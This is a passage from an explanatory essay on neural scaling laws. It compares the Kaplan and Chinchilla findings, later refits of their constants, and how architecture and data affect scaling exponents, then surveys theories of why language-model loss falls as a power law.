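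"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". It advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice or something close to it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

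In 2022 a team at DeepMind overturned the advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A small model has too little capacity and a large one sees too little text, so the losses form a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget. In the third, they fitted one formula to all the results:

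L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor of the text would still have. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to training on a limited number of tokens. A and B are coefficients, and α and β are exponents. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 18 per cent, so even a perfect predictor usually could not predict the next token with confidence.

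The exponents look much larger than Kaplan's mainly because they describe only the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Strictly, each tenfold increase in compute reduces this part of the loss, rather than the total, by the same percentage.

All three methods implied that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. In the formula, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. DeepMind then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test the team ran, although Gopher was four times bigger.

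This comparison is an imperfect test of the formula because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer and stored its parameters more precisely during training, and those changes also helped in smaller trials. It therefore fails Woodward's condition that an intervention should change only the variable under study. Hoffmann and colleagues had a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. They trained two models with the same compute and settings, one at the size Kaplan's rule recommended and one at the size their own rule recommended. The model sized by their rule was smaller and performed better.

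### What later analysis did to the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the way that team had scheduled the learning rate. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that most of the discrepancy arose because Kaplan's team had left the embedding parameters out of its parameter counts. These parameters make up the table that converts each token into numbers. They are a tiny fraction of the total in a very large model, but can be half of it in a model with about twenty million parameters.

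Pearce and Song started from the 2022 formula, excluded the embedding table from the parameter count, considered only the model sizes Kaplan's team had used, and recovered an exponent close to Kaplan's. They then trained five tiny models. When they counted every parameter, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49. The exponent for the same models was 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They concluded that the relationship in Kaplan's variables is not a power law, though it looks like one over the range he measured.

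The 2022 constants also had problems. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size coefficient, A | 406 | 482 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
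| Data coefficient, B | 411 | 2,085 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program averaged errors it should have summed, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had fewer than 500. The original formula put the optimum at 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants remove this discrepancy and shrink the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla from about 0.06 to about 0.03.

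So the fitted constants changed a lot, but the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters hardly changed. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the published model sizes differ by up to 15 per cent from the sizes implied by the published designs. Correcting them left the ratio at about 20. They then deliberately altered the sizes to test how the fit would change. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the coefficient A but not the exponent. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, which is roughly what happens when someone includes or omits the embeddings, gave exponents from 0.20 to 0.48. Anyone who reports that a new design has a better exponent therefore has to show that the improvement doesn't come from how they counted parameters.

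Researchers still dispute the methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the valley method, the most widely copied of the three, on loss surfaces less symmetric than the original. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, the study that trained transformers on random walks, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues recommend abandoning the two-variable formula because they found that it often fits worse than separate curves for size and data, and they think it lacks theoretical support. They also warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

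The relationship can still be called a law. A gas expands in proportion to its temperature only if temperature is measured from absolute zero, so the proportionality fails in Celsius. Kaplan's team had in effect used a scale with the wrong zero. But the episode shows that a good fit guarantees little. A straight line that fit the data over a millionfold range led to the wrong advice just beyond that range, and several companies built very expensive models based on that advice.

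The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is also less of a natural constant than it sounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users often trains a smaller model on far more text per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

Hestness's finding that a network's design changes the coefficient but not the exponent became the conventional wisdom. *Neural Scaling Universality*, a June 2026 position paper by Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT, develops it into the hypothesis that today's language models belong to one class with fixed exponents because of how such networks learn and represent text. On their account, the loss above the floor has three parts, which are inversely proportional to the network's width, its depth and the cube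 root of training time, respectively. For a well-proportioned network, this gives exponents of 1/3 for parameters, 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute, so ten times the compute would remove about a third of the loss above the floor.

Liu and Gore therefore want researchers to focus on the coefficients, where they expect the near-term gains. The hypothesis also accounts for Kaplan's finding about shape. In Liu and Gore's fit, the best width for the Chinchilla models is about 64 times the number of layers, but any width from 20 to 180 times the number of layers adds less than 5 per cent to the reducible loss.

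The paper tests its formula on three families of models and finds good agreement. When the exponent for training time was allowed to vary freely in the Pythia family, a public series of eight models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. This is encouraging but not a severe test. For the Chinchilla data, the paper cites exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 as both being close to 1/3, though they are two fits to the same experiments. All three families are also ordinary transformers trained on text, so the results show that the exponents are similar among closely related models, but not that no design could change them.

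The most direct evidence against fixed exponents came three months later. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) began training networks with fewer layers and switched on more partway through. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so training a deep network from the start may waste some compute. For a fair comparison, they found the best settings for each design separately.

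At 10^20 operations, an ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing network to reach the same loss. The ratio rose to 1.8 at about 10^21, and the researchers project 2.7 at 10^25. A much simpler change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an early representation of the input, gave a 1.25-times advantage at 10^20 that also widened with scale. The researchers suspect that nobody had noticed the effect because earlier studies did not retune each design for each scale.

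Their growing network, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of language tests using about a twentieth of the compute. An ordinary transformer trained their way would have needed only 1.8 times as much compute as the growing one. Most of the twentyfold saving must therefore come from other differences between their training and OpenAI's in 2020, which affect the coefficient or the data.

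The change in slope is modest. Between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, the projected advantage grows by about a tenth for each tenfold increase in compute. The projection also extends nearly four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run by Chen and colleagues, who note that techniques that help small models can stop helping large ones. Still, that run used eight times the compute of any run used to fit the curve, and its result fell on the predicted curve.

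Liu and Gore had predicted that looped transformers, which pass the signal through the same layers several times, would change only the coefficients. Chen and colleagues agree that reusing layers is not enough by itself to improve the exponent. The simple change between blocks is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis of fixed exponents, because it leaves an otherwise standard transformer. Liu and Gore allow that other classes with other exponents may exist, so they could assign the new designs to one of those. To keep the hypothesis testable, they would have to say which class a design belongs to before anyone measures its exponent.

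Older results had already suggested that architecture can matter. Kaplan's team found that LSTMs matched transformers on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction depends on text much further back. Chen and colleagues interpret this as an example of a better exponent. Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel sub-networks and run only a few of them for each token. A 2022 study by Clark and others found that their advantage faded in very large models, while a 2024 study by Krajewski and others predicted that it would grow. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the 2022 study kept the number of training tokens fixed, which may have understated the benefit. What the experimenter holds constant can therefore affect whether a design appears to change the slope.

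*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) collects further evidence for and against the view that scaling exponents stay the same when the network changes. When a molecule rotates, the forces between its atoms rotate with it. Among networks that predict these forces, designs with that symmetry built in scale with different exponents from designs that have to learn it. On an artificial language with nested rules, convolutional networks, whose layout mirrors the nesting, improved faster than transformers. But one study found that the exponent for data stayed steady under several changes to the model and training. Another got its most stable predictions by giving every optimizer the same exponents and its own multiplier.

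Wang attributes differences in exponents to one system capturing the structure of a task faster than another. That fits these cases, because a designer who knows the symmetries of molecules can build them into a network, whereas nobody has a comparably exact description of all the text on the Web. It would also explain why the exponent has been especially hard to change in language models.

Changing the optimizer has mostly changed the scaling law's coefficient. According to work that Chen and colleagues cite, Adam needs about 1.4 times as much compute across scales to match Muon, a more recent optimizer, provided the experimenter adjusts the settings correctly as the models grow. Wrong adjustments can make Muon's advantage appear to grow or shrink with scale.

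### Changing the data

The type of data affects the exponent more than most changes to the network do. Hestness's exponents differed by a factor of four or five between words and photographs, while two very different networks for predicting words had almost identical exponents.

The differences are smaller within written text. Kaplan's team trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher than on the web pages by a roughly constant amount and fell with nearly the same exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their valley experiment on a different collection of web pages and on computer code. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 for the web pages and 0.53 for the code, close to their main result and far from Kaplan's 0.73.

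Barkeshli and colleagues simplified language in stages. They trained transformers on text written by small language models with four layers, then two, then one, and finally on text generated from a table of only how often each token follows another. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. This 0.5 fits poorly with the 1/3 that Liu and Gore propose, although the two teams fitted their curves differently. For transformers trained on random walks, the curves were much steeper than is usual for language, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.0 for model size.

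Rao thinks that any coherent data would do, whereas Farrell and colleagues think that the human origin of the data is essential. The loss curves appeared even when the training data were random walks, which nobody wrote, so Rao is right about the regularity. But a model trained on random walks cannot do useful tasks such as helping with a job application, and those abilities may depend on human culture.

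Data quality is more clearly a matter of engineering. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveys more than fifty studies, including one in which a better mixture of sources cut training steps by 27 per cent. The best mixture also depends on scale, since small models gain most from clean, encyclopedic text like Wikipedia, while larger ones gain more from varied web text. Besiroglu and colleagues note that with better data, the best division of compute shifts towards larger models and fewer tokens. If a developer improves its data as it scales up, the resulting curve therefore reflects both better data and more compute.

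### Curves that bend or break

Hestness and colleagues expected the straight line to hold only in the middle of the learning curve. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. With more data, its error follows the power law until the curve flattens near the floor. In their image experiments, the network did no better than guessing until it had seen about 25 pictures of each kind of object. They had not reached the flat region in any real application.

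They also saw networks fall behind the trend on the largest datasets. They treated this as a sign of poor settings, and usually closed a good part of the gap by increasing the learning rate and the number of examples per step. Blaming deviations on poor settings can make a law untestable, but here the remedy was specific and mostly worked, which would not have happened if the trend had really ended there. The straight line therefore describes well-tuned networks, and tuning gets harder as networks grow.

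Kaplan's team found a visible bump where the best network changed from one layer to two. They also calculated where their own laws had to fail. They recommended increasing data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the loss predicted from the amount of data, which is impossible. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and 10^4 petaflop-days (about 9 × 10^23 operations), give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla came close to that amount of compute two years later, but by then the advice was to increase data as fast as model size. The two predictions then fall at nearly the same rate and most of the contradiction goes away, so the apparent limit of language models was largely a consequence of the earlier recommendation.

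Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a bend. When they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results, the slopes differed, which suggested that the best models at very high compute might be even smaller than their formula implied. They acknowledged that the formula left out this curvature.

Scaling trends break more sharply outside ordinary language training. Sengupta and colleagues describe work by Ethan Caballero and others on "broken" scaling laws, in which performance has inflection points and can get worse before it improves. They also report that the performance of image transformers levels off at extreme compute, with noticeable gains only on datasets of more than a billion images. In models that combine images and text, enlarging the image-processing part sometimes made results worse.

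Running out of fresh text causes another kind of bend in the scaling curve. In the surveyed work, repeating the same text up to about four times was nearly as good as using new text, but after about sixteen repetitions, further passes added almost nothing. Network design can reduce this effect. When Chen and colleagues trained for ten passes over a small dataset, networks that reused their layers were less prone to memorizing it, and an ordinary transformer needed 2.2 times the compute to do as well.

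If a scaling law states the conditions under which it holds, a bend outside those conditions does not refute it, just as a gas turning to liquid does not refute Boyle's law. The bends caused by repeated text and bad settings are of this kind, since experimenters can produce and reverse them at will. The inflection points are a bigger problem for forecasters, because someone who has measured only the part of a curve before a break cannot tell from those measurements that the break is coming.

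### The verdict on the first test

The scaling curve keeps its form when the network changes. Error has fallen as a power law in LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers, under several optimizers, and on text, code, speech, photographs and random walks. In Haavelmo's example, much smaller changes to the car would break the relation between gas pedal and speed. But all these systems are neural networks that learn by making many small corrections to their parameters, so the evidence is a weak guide to very different kinds of machine learning.

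The exponent stays the same under some changes to the network but not all. For standard networks trained on ordinary text, it has been hard to change, and some of the apparent exceptions came from counting parameters differently or ignoring the floor. But it changes with the type of data, and the experiments with molecules and growing networks show that a designer can sometimes change it too. The coefficient changes with the network, as expected, because lowering it is most of what engineers do.

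This supports the discovery view on its central claim. Even if today's AI companies had never existed, anyone who trained neural networks at increasing scale would very probably have found loss falling along a power law. They might not have progressed as fast, though. Under a power law, ten times the data can remove 14 per cent of the error or half of it, and two groups on parallel curves can need very different amounts of compute for the same result. The strongest evidence for the invention view would be a new design whose advantage over the ordinary transformer kept widening in the largest training runs. The advantage of Chen and colleagues' growing networks does widen, but their largest run used only about 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022.

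## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

The second test is whether anyone can derive the scaling law from something more fundamental. This matters because someone who knew what produces the scaling curve could predict where it should hold and what might make it steeper.

Under a power law, each doubling of the training text removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above its floor, so each further reduction by that fraction takes twice as much additional text as the last. If every extra billion words removed the same fraction instead, loss would fall exponentially and soon come close to its floor. Theorists disagree about whether the increasing difficulty comes from the data, the network or learning by example itself.

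### The dimension of the data

A photograph with a million pixels takes a million numbers to specify, so it is a point in a space with a million dimensions. But photographs of one chair that differ only in camera position and lighting would need only a few numbers to tell them apart. They lie on a surface with few dimensions inside the larger space, called a manifold. The number of independent directions along the manifold is its intrinsic dimension, d.

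Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived a power law from this picture. (Kaplan is the same physicist who led the OpenAI scaling study.) Suppose a network divides the surface into N small cells, roughly one per parameter, and approximates the right answer in each cell with a flat piece. If each cell has sides of length s, then N = s^(−d). A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the usual measures of loss grow as the square of the miss, so loss is proportional to s⁴. Putting the two together gives

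L ∝ N^(−4/d)

and the exponent for model size is about 4/d.

Halving the sides of the cells cuts the loss to a sixteenth, but in d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many parameters. That is 16 times as many in four dimensions and about nine quadrillion times as many in 53. For data with many dimensions, loss should therefore fall slowly over a very long range, as it does for language. The theory also explains why different architectures have similar exponents, since they all have to cover the same surface.

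To test this, Sharma and Kaplan measured d separately, using the distances between neighbouring points in the last layer of a trained network. In a space of many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than its nearest, so they could estimate d from the ratio of the two distances. They then made artificial data with random "teacher" networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. The exponents matched 4/d closely. In another version, the teacher's output was a sum of separate functions of three inputs each. A student can learn these functions separately, so the exponent should depend on the dimension of the largest one and not on the total number of dimensions, and it did. Results from small image classifiers also fitted the theory, though the trend was clear on only one of the four datasets.

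Language fitted the theory much less well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This doesn't refute the theory, because 4/d is only the slowest rate it allows, and data with special structure can be easier to learn. Sharma and Kaplan conceded that an exact match would have been more exciting. Their method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of text it gave about 7, so language may not have the same dimension throughout.

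On this theory, the regularity comes mostly from the data, and the 4 comes from general facts about approximating smooth curves with flat pieces. Designers still have some influence over the steepness of the curve, because d is the dimension of the data as the network represents it. An architecture that represented the same data on a surface with fewer dimensions would have a steeper curve.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

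*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta. A quantum might be one skill, such as continuing a numbered list, or one fact, such as the capital of France. A model either knows such a fact or doesn't, so a smooth surface is an odd way to picture it. In this theory, networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th quantum helping with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

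After a network has learned the first n quanta, the remaining loss is the sum of the contributions from the quanta it hasn't learned, which is proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the exponent for size is α. For data, suppose a quantum must appear some minimum number of times before the network learns it. Rarer quanta need a larger dataset to reach that number, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

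Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to these specifications, with 500 tasks that each asked whether three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits held an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the theory predicted exponents of 0.4 for size and 0.29 for data. The overall loss roughly followed these curves, though the results for size were noisier. On any single task, however, the networks switched abruptly from guessing to answering correctly, so the smooth overall curve was an average over hundreds of jumps.

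If language models work the same way, loss can fall predictably while individual abilities appear suddenly, and the dispute about emergent abilities is partly about what to average. A forecaster could estimate when a skill will appear from how often it helps predict the training text.

The evidence from real language models is thin. For most words, loss improved at several model sizes rather than one. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to several quanta contributing to the same prediction, but they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. To count quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would push the model's parameters in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense; one consisted of continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope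 of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. These agree within the uncertainty of at least 0.2, but only because the test is so imprecise. The scaling exponent is the steepness of the slope minus 1, so the measurement implies an exponent of 0.24, with a margin of error from about 0.04 to 0.44, while the models' actual exponent was 0.083.

The link between the two exponents provides a stricter test, because the exponent for data should always be smaller than the one for size. In the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponent was 0.28 for data and 0.34 for size. The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues changed these to 0.37 for data and 0.35 for size, whereas the link predicts about 0.26 for data when the exponent for size is 0.35. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quanta model predicts the exponent for size well but usually puts the one for training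 steps too low. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two are equal.

### From word counts to loss

Michaud and colleagues assume that the usefulness of skills follows a power law. One reason to believe this is that word frequencies also follow one. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) proves a chain of theorems that leads from this law to a limit on how fast any language model can improve.

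The first link is Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a text of length t grows as a power law, t^β, with β below 1. If β is 0.8, a text ten times as long contains about 6.3 times as many different words. New words keep appearing because so many words are rare, but they appear at longer and longer intervals.

Hilberg's hypothesis is a similar claim about information. It says that the information in a text of length t has two parts. The first is unpredictability that remains however much one has read, and it grows in proportion to t. The second grows only as t^β and is roughly what a reader can learn along the way. Dębowski gets from Heaps' law to this hypothesis with an artificial text called a Santa Fe process, in which each statement picks a numbered yes-or-no fact and gives the answer. Each answer is a surprise only the first time, so the second part grows with the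 number of different facts mentioned, just as a vocabulary grows.

The last step applies to every kind of learner. A model trained on t tokens cannot have learned facts missing from those tokens, and the share of such facts in the text that follows shrinks only as t^(−(1−β)). The data exponent can therefore be at most 1 − β. A similar argument about how much information a model can store limits the model-size exponent to (1 − β)/β.

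Researchers have used compression programs, which shrink a text by finding its regularities, to estimate β at about 0.8. The two limits are then 0.2 and 0.25. Dębowski compares them with Kaplan's exponents of 0.095 and 0.076, which are well below both limits. This comparison favors the theorem, because the theorem concerns the loss above the floor and Kaplan's team did not subtract a floor. The two fits that did subtract one gave exponents for data of 0.28 and 0.37, both above the limit of 0.2. Either 0.8 is too high for the text that companies train on, or real text breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

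Dębowski's argument depends on several assumptions. He proves the step from Zipf's law to Heaps' law only for words that depend on one another to a limited extent, and the step to Hilberg's law only for texts like the Santa Fe process, which he calls a mathematical abstraction and not a literal model of language. He also considers his treatment of compute fragile. The chain is more useful for suggesting what kind of law the scaling law might be. If it holds, part of the curve is a property of texts, and a better architecture cannot change that part.

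### Two measurements that predict an exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, published in February 2026 by a group of physicists (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues), predicts the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data. It calculates the exponent from two measurements of the training text, with no parameters to adjust afterwards. Because it predicts a specific number, it is easier to refute than a theory that gives only limits.

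Their starting point is that the next word is easier to guess for someone who can make use of more of the preceding words. A model can learn to use the word n places back only if its training text is large enough to reveal that words n places apart are related. Such relations weaken with distance, roughly as n^(−β), where β is a different quantity from Dębowski's. In a text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent relations with a strength of about 1/√P. The model can therefore look back only to the distance at which the real relation is about as strong as the chance ones. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives that distance:

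n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second measurement is how much the extra context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives the scaling law:

loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, the calculation is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185.

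| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, how fast uncertainty falls with more context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, how fast relations between tokens weaken with distance | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent for data | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth in usable context from ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Fall in loss above the floor from ten times the data | 35 per cent | 28 per cent |

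They then trained transformers from scratch on larger and larger portions of each collection. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions, within the margins of error, for up to ten of the first twelve points on TinyStories and for all eight on WikiText. In a more demanding test, the researchers plotted a separate learning curve for each context length. The original curves were far apart, but they fell onto a single curve when the researchers stretched the axes by amounts calculated from β and γ.

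This is the most impressive result in the field so far, but it has a few weaknesses. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because there are far too many possible contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained networks. Several architectures gave consistent values, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and this suggests γ is a property of the text. The models in these experiments could use only a few dozen tokens of context, whereas commercial models handle more than 100,000 and train on trillions of tokens. The rescaled curves also leave out the loss floor, and this omission can distort an exponent. The theory covers only data and has no formula for model size or compute.

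It also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever is within its reach, so that its limited reach is what limits its performance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and older statistical methods, which should have much worse exponents. They think a broad range of deep architectures may share one exponent and differ only in their coefficients, but they don't rule out an architecture with a better exponent. In toy languages with nested rules, convolutional networks can learn structure before the relations between pairs of tokens can be distinguished from chance, and they beat the limit that applies to transformers. An architecture that did the same for English would have a steeper curve.

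### Power laws from data that contain none

The last three theories all derive the power law in loss from another power law that they assume. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows with random-walk experiments that this assumption isn't necessary. In one experiment, a walker moves among about 8,000 points, which act as the words of a language, joined by some 50,000 random links. It visits all the points about equally often, so no word is rare, and the correlation between its past and present positions decays exponentially. Even so, a power law fit the relationship between loss and the amount of data with an average squared error about 1/24 that of the best exponential curve.

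Sampling error partly explains the power law. A learner can predict the walk by counting how often each point follows another. Counts from a sample are slightly off, as in an opinion poll, and the errors shrink as the sample grows. For a learner that simply counts, the loss above the floor is proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, so sampling alone produces a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers' exponent for data was about 0.75, so they improved more slowly with data than simple counting would have.

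Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that scaling laws are a generic feature of learning to predict sequences. That is a little strong, since they tested only transformers, but the counting argument supports it. Because learning from a sample can produce a power law by itself, the puzzle about language is why its exponent is so much smaller than 1. The long tail of rare words and weak relations could still be the reason.

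Another explanation attributes the power law to how the network stores features. A layer that is m numbers wide has only m directions at right angles to one another. A language model needs to track far more features than that, such as whether the text is in French or whether a quotation is still open, so it has to store them in directions that partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading one feature then picks up interference from the others. The square of the overlap between two random directions is 1/m on average, so doubling the width halves this error, regardless of what the features are or how often they occur. Cagnetta and colleagues credit Liu and others (2025) with showing that superposition can produce a power law even when the features contain none.

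This would explain one of the three parts of Liu and Gore's formula for the loss, the part that is inversely proportional to width. If depth grows with width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, and the error falls as N^(−1/3), matching the exponent they propose for size. The exponent would then come from geometry and would be the same for any network that crowds many features into few dimensions. But geometry cannot fully explain the exponent for size, because that exponent changed steadily when Barkeshli's team simplified the text.

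### Renormalization and universality

Liu and Gore borrow an idea from physics when they say that today's language models belong to one class with fixed exponents. At high pressure and about 374°C, liquid water and steam become indistinguishable. As the temperature approaches that point, the difference in their densities shrinks as a power law. Certain magnets lose their magnetism as they approach a quite different temperature, following a power law with the same exponent. Physicists call this universality, and systems that share their exponents form a universality class, though the coefficients differ between materials.

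Renormalization explained why very different physical systems can have the same exponents. Applied to a magnet, the method replaces each small block of atoms with its average, shrinks the result back to the original scale, and repeats. Most details, such as the exact forces between neighbouring atoms, matter less after each round, while a few, such as whether the magnet is a thin film or a solid block, continue to matter. Systems that end up with the same averaged description have the same exponents. People who hold the discovery view would like to show the same for deep learning, with architecture and optimizer among the details that stop mattering.

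Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, applied the procedure to a simplified class of networks. They began with infinitely wide networks, whose behaviour theorists can calculate exactly, and added a small disturbance, such as the effect of finite width. Their data consist of patterns whose strength falls as a power law from the strongest to the weakest, and a network needs more examples to learn the weaker ones. They averaged over the patterns too weak to learn from the available data, instead of blurring blocks of atoms, and then rescaled the rest. For these networks, the disturbance matters less as the amount of data grows, and the learning curve approaches that of the undisturbed network.

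That is universality in the physicist's sense, but in a much simpler system than a language model. The disturbances are weak, whereas real networks are far from the infinitely wide ideal. The power law is also in the data from the start, so the calculation shows why it survives changes to the network but not where it comes from. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that nobody has a precise notion of "scale" for data or models. In a magnet, scale is distance, so zooming out has an agreed meaning. Until someone defines zooming out for a language model, its universality class remains an analogy supported by some encouraging measurements.

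### The case for a mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon and colleagues, April 2026) proposes uniting this kind of work under the name "learning mechanics". The theory would predict averages, such as the loss or the general course of training, but not individual parameters, much as the physics of gases ignores individual molecules. The paper offers five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging and pairs each with a practice in physics.

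| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases that theorists can solve | Networks with every nonlinear step removed, which learn the strongest patterns first | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Networks of infinite width | The ideal gas law, derived for infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | The laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke |
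| Training settings that researchers can separate and understand | Rules for changing the learning rate as a network gets wider | The Reynolds number, which tells an engineer whether flow in a pipe will be turbulent |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Convolutional networks and transformers that do about equally well on images, given the same compute, data and training recipe | Boiling liquids and magnets with the same exponents |

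The strongest of these lines of work are those where a theory gets a number right. During one basic form of training, the curvature of the loss around the network's current position rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays there. Theorists can explain this limit. At any higher curvature, each step overshoots by more than the last. They can now also predict the path of the parameters closely, but they still can't fully explain why the curvature rises. The work on infinite width led to a recipe called maximal update parameterization, which lets developers tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one.

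Simon and colleagues claim less about the scaling laws themselves. They list predicting the exponents from first principles as an open problem, call it a decisive test of any theory, and say that no framework passes it reliably across realistic settings. They mention work by Cagnetta's group as recent progress.

*Quick paper review*, a response on the forum LessWrong that month, argued that the applications are weak for such a confident title. The reviewer said that learning mechanics has mostly explained things engineers already knew. The rules about learning rates were an exception, but the reviewer noted that experiments or a toy model can also produce them. The programme doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so the reviewer thought it could succeed on its own terms and still fall short of a theory of deep learning.

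One commenter went further and suggested that the missing theory is a theory of data, since so much sophisticated mathematics has explained nothing about the best language models. The reviewer answered that the learner must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also think both are necessary, and the formula from Cagnetta's group uses both, combining two statistics of text with an assumption about how deep networks learn.

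The best general reply to the critics comes from a comment on a related post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. The commenter imagined somebody dismissing early physics because none of its tools explained the sun even approximately. A young theory explains only a tiny fraction of what people observe until enough of its parts are in place. Several sciences grew in roughly this way, but supporters of a programme that was making no progress could say the same thing. A prediction that could have failed is better evidence, and the defenders have a good example in the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, which had no free parameters to adjust if the slopes had come out wrong. Engineers haven't yet learned anything useful from it, so the reviewer's complaint about applications stands.

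### Is a law about human language a law of nature?

If the exponent for language comes from the statistics of text, which people wrote, it seems to be a fact about a human product, like the average length of a novel.

Hilberg's law, at least, is something nobody chose. Dębowski reports that the estimate of 0.8 for β hardly differs between languages of very different types, whether written in an alphabet or in characters like those of Chinese, and he considers the law a plausible universal of human language. If he is right, laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco face the same limit and cannot change it. The law resembles Mendel's in this respect. It may not be specific to humans, since Zipf's law has counterparts in ecology and economics, and random typing would also produce it.

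Developers, however, choose the training text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and its predicted exponent is about a third higher than WikiText's. The difference may be due more to the simplicity of the stories than to the fact that models wrote them. Still, a company that trains its models on text from other models is partly responsible for the statistics that determine its scaling curve.

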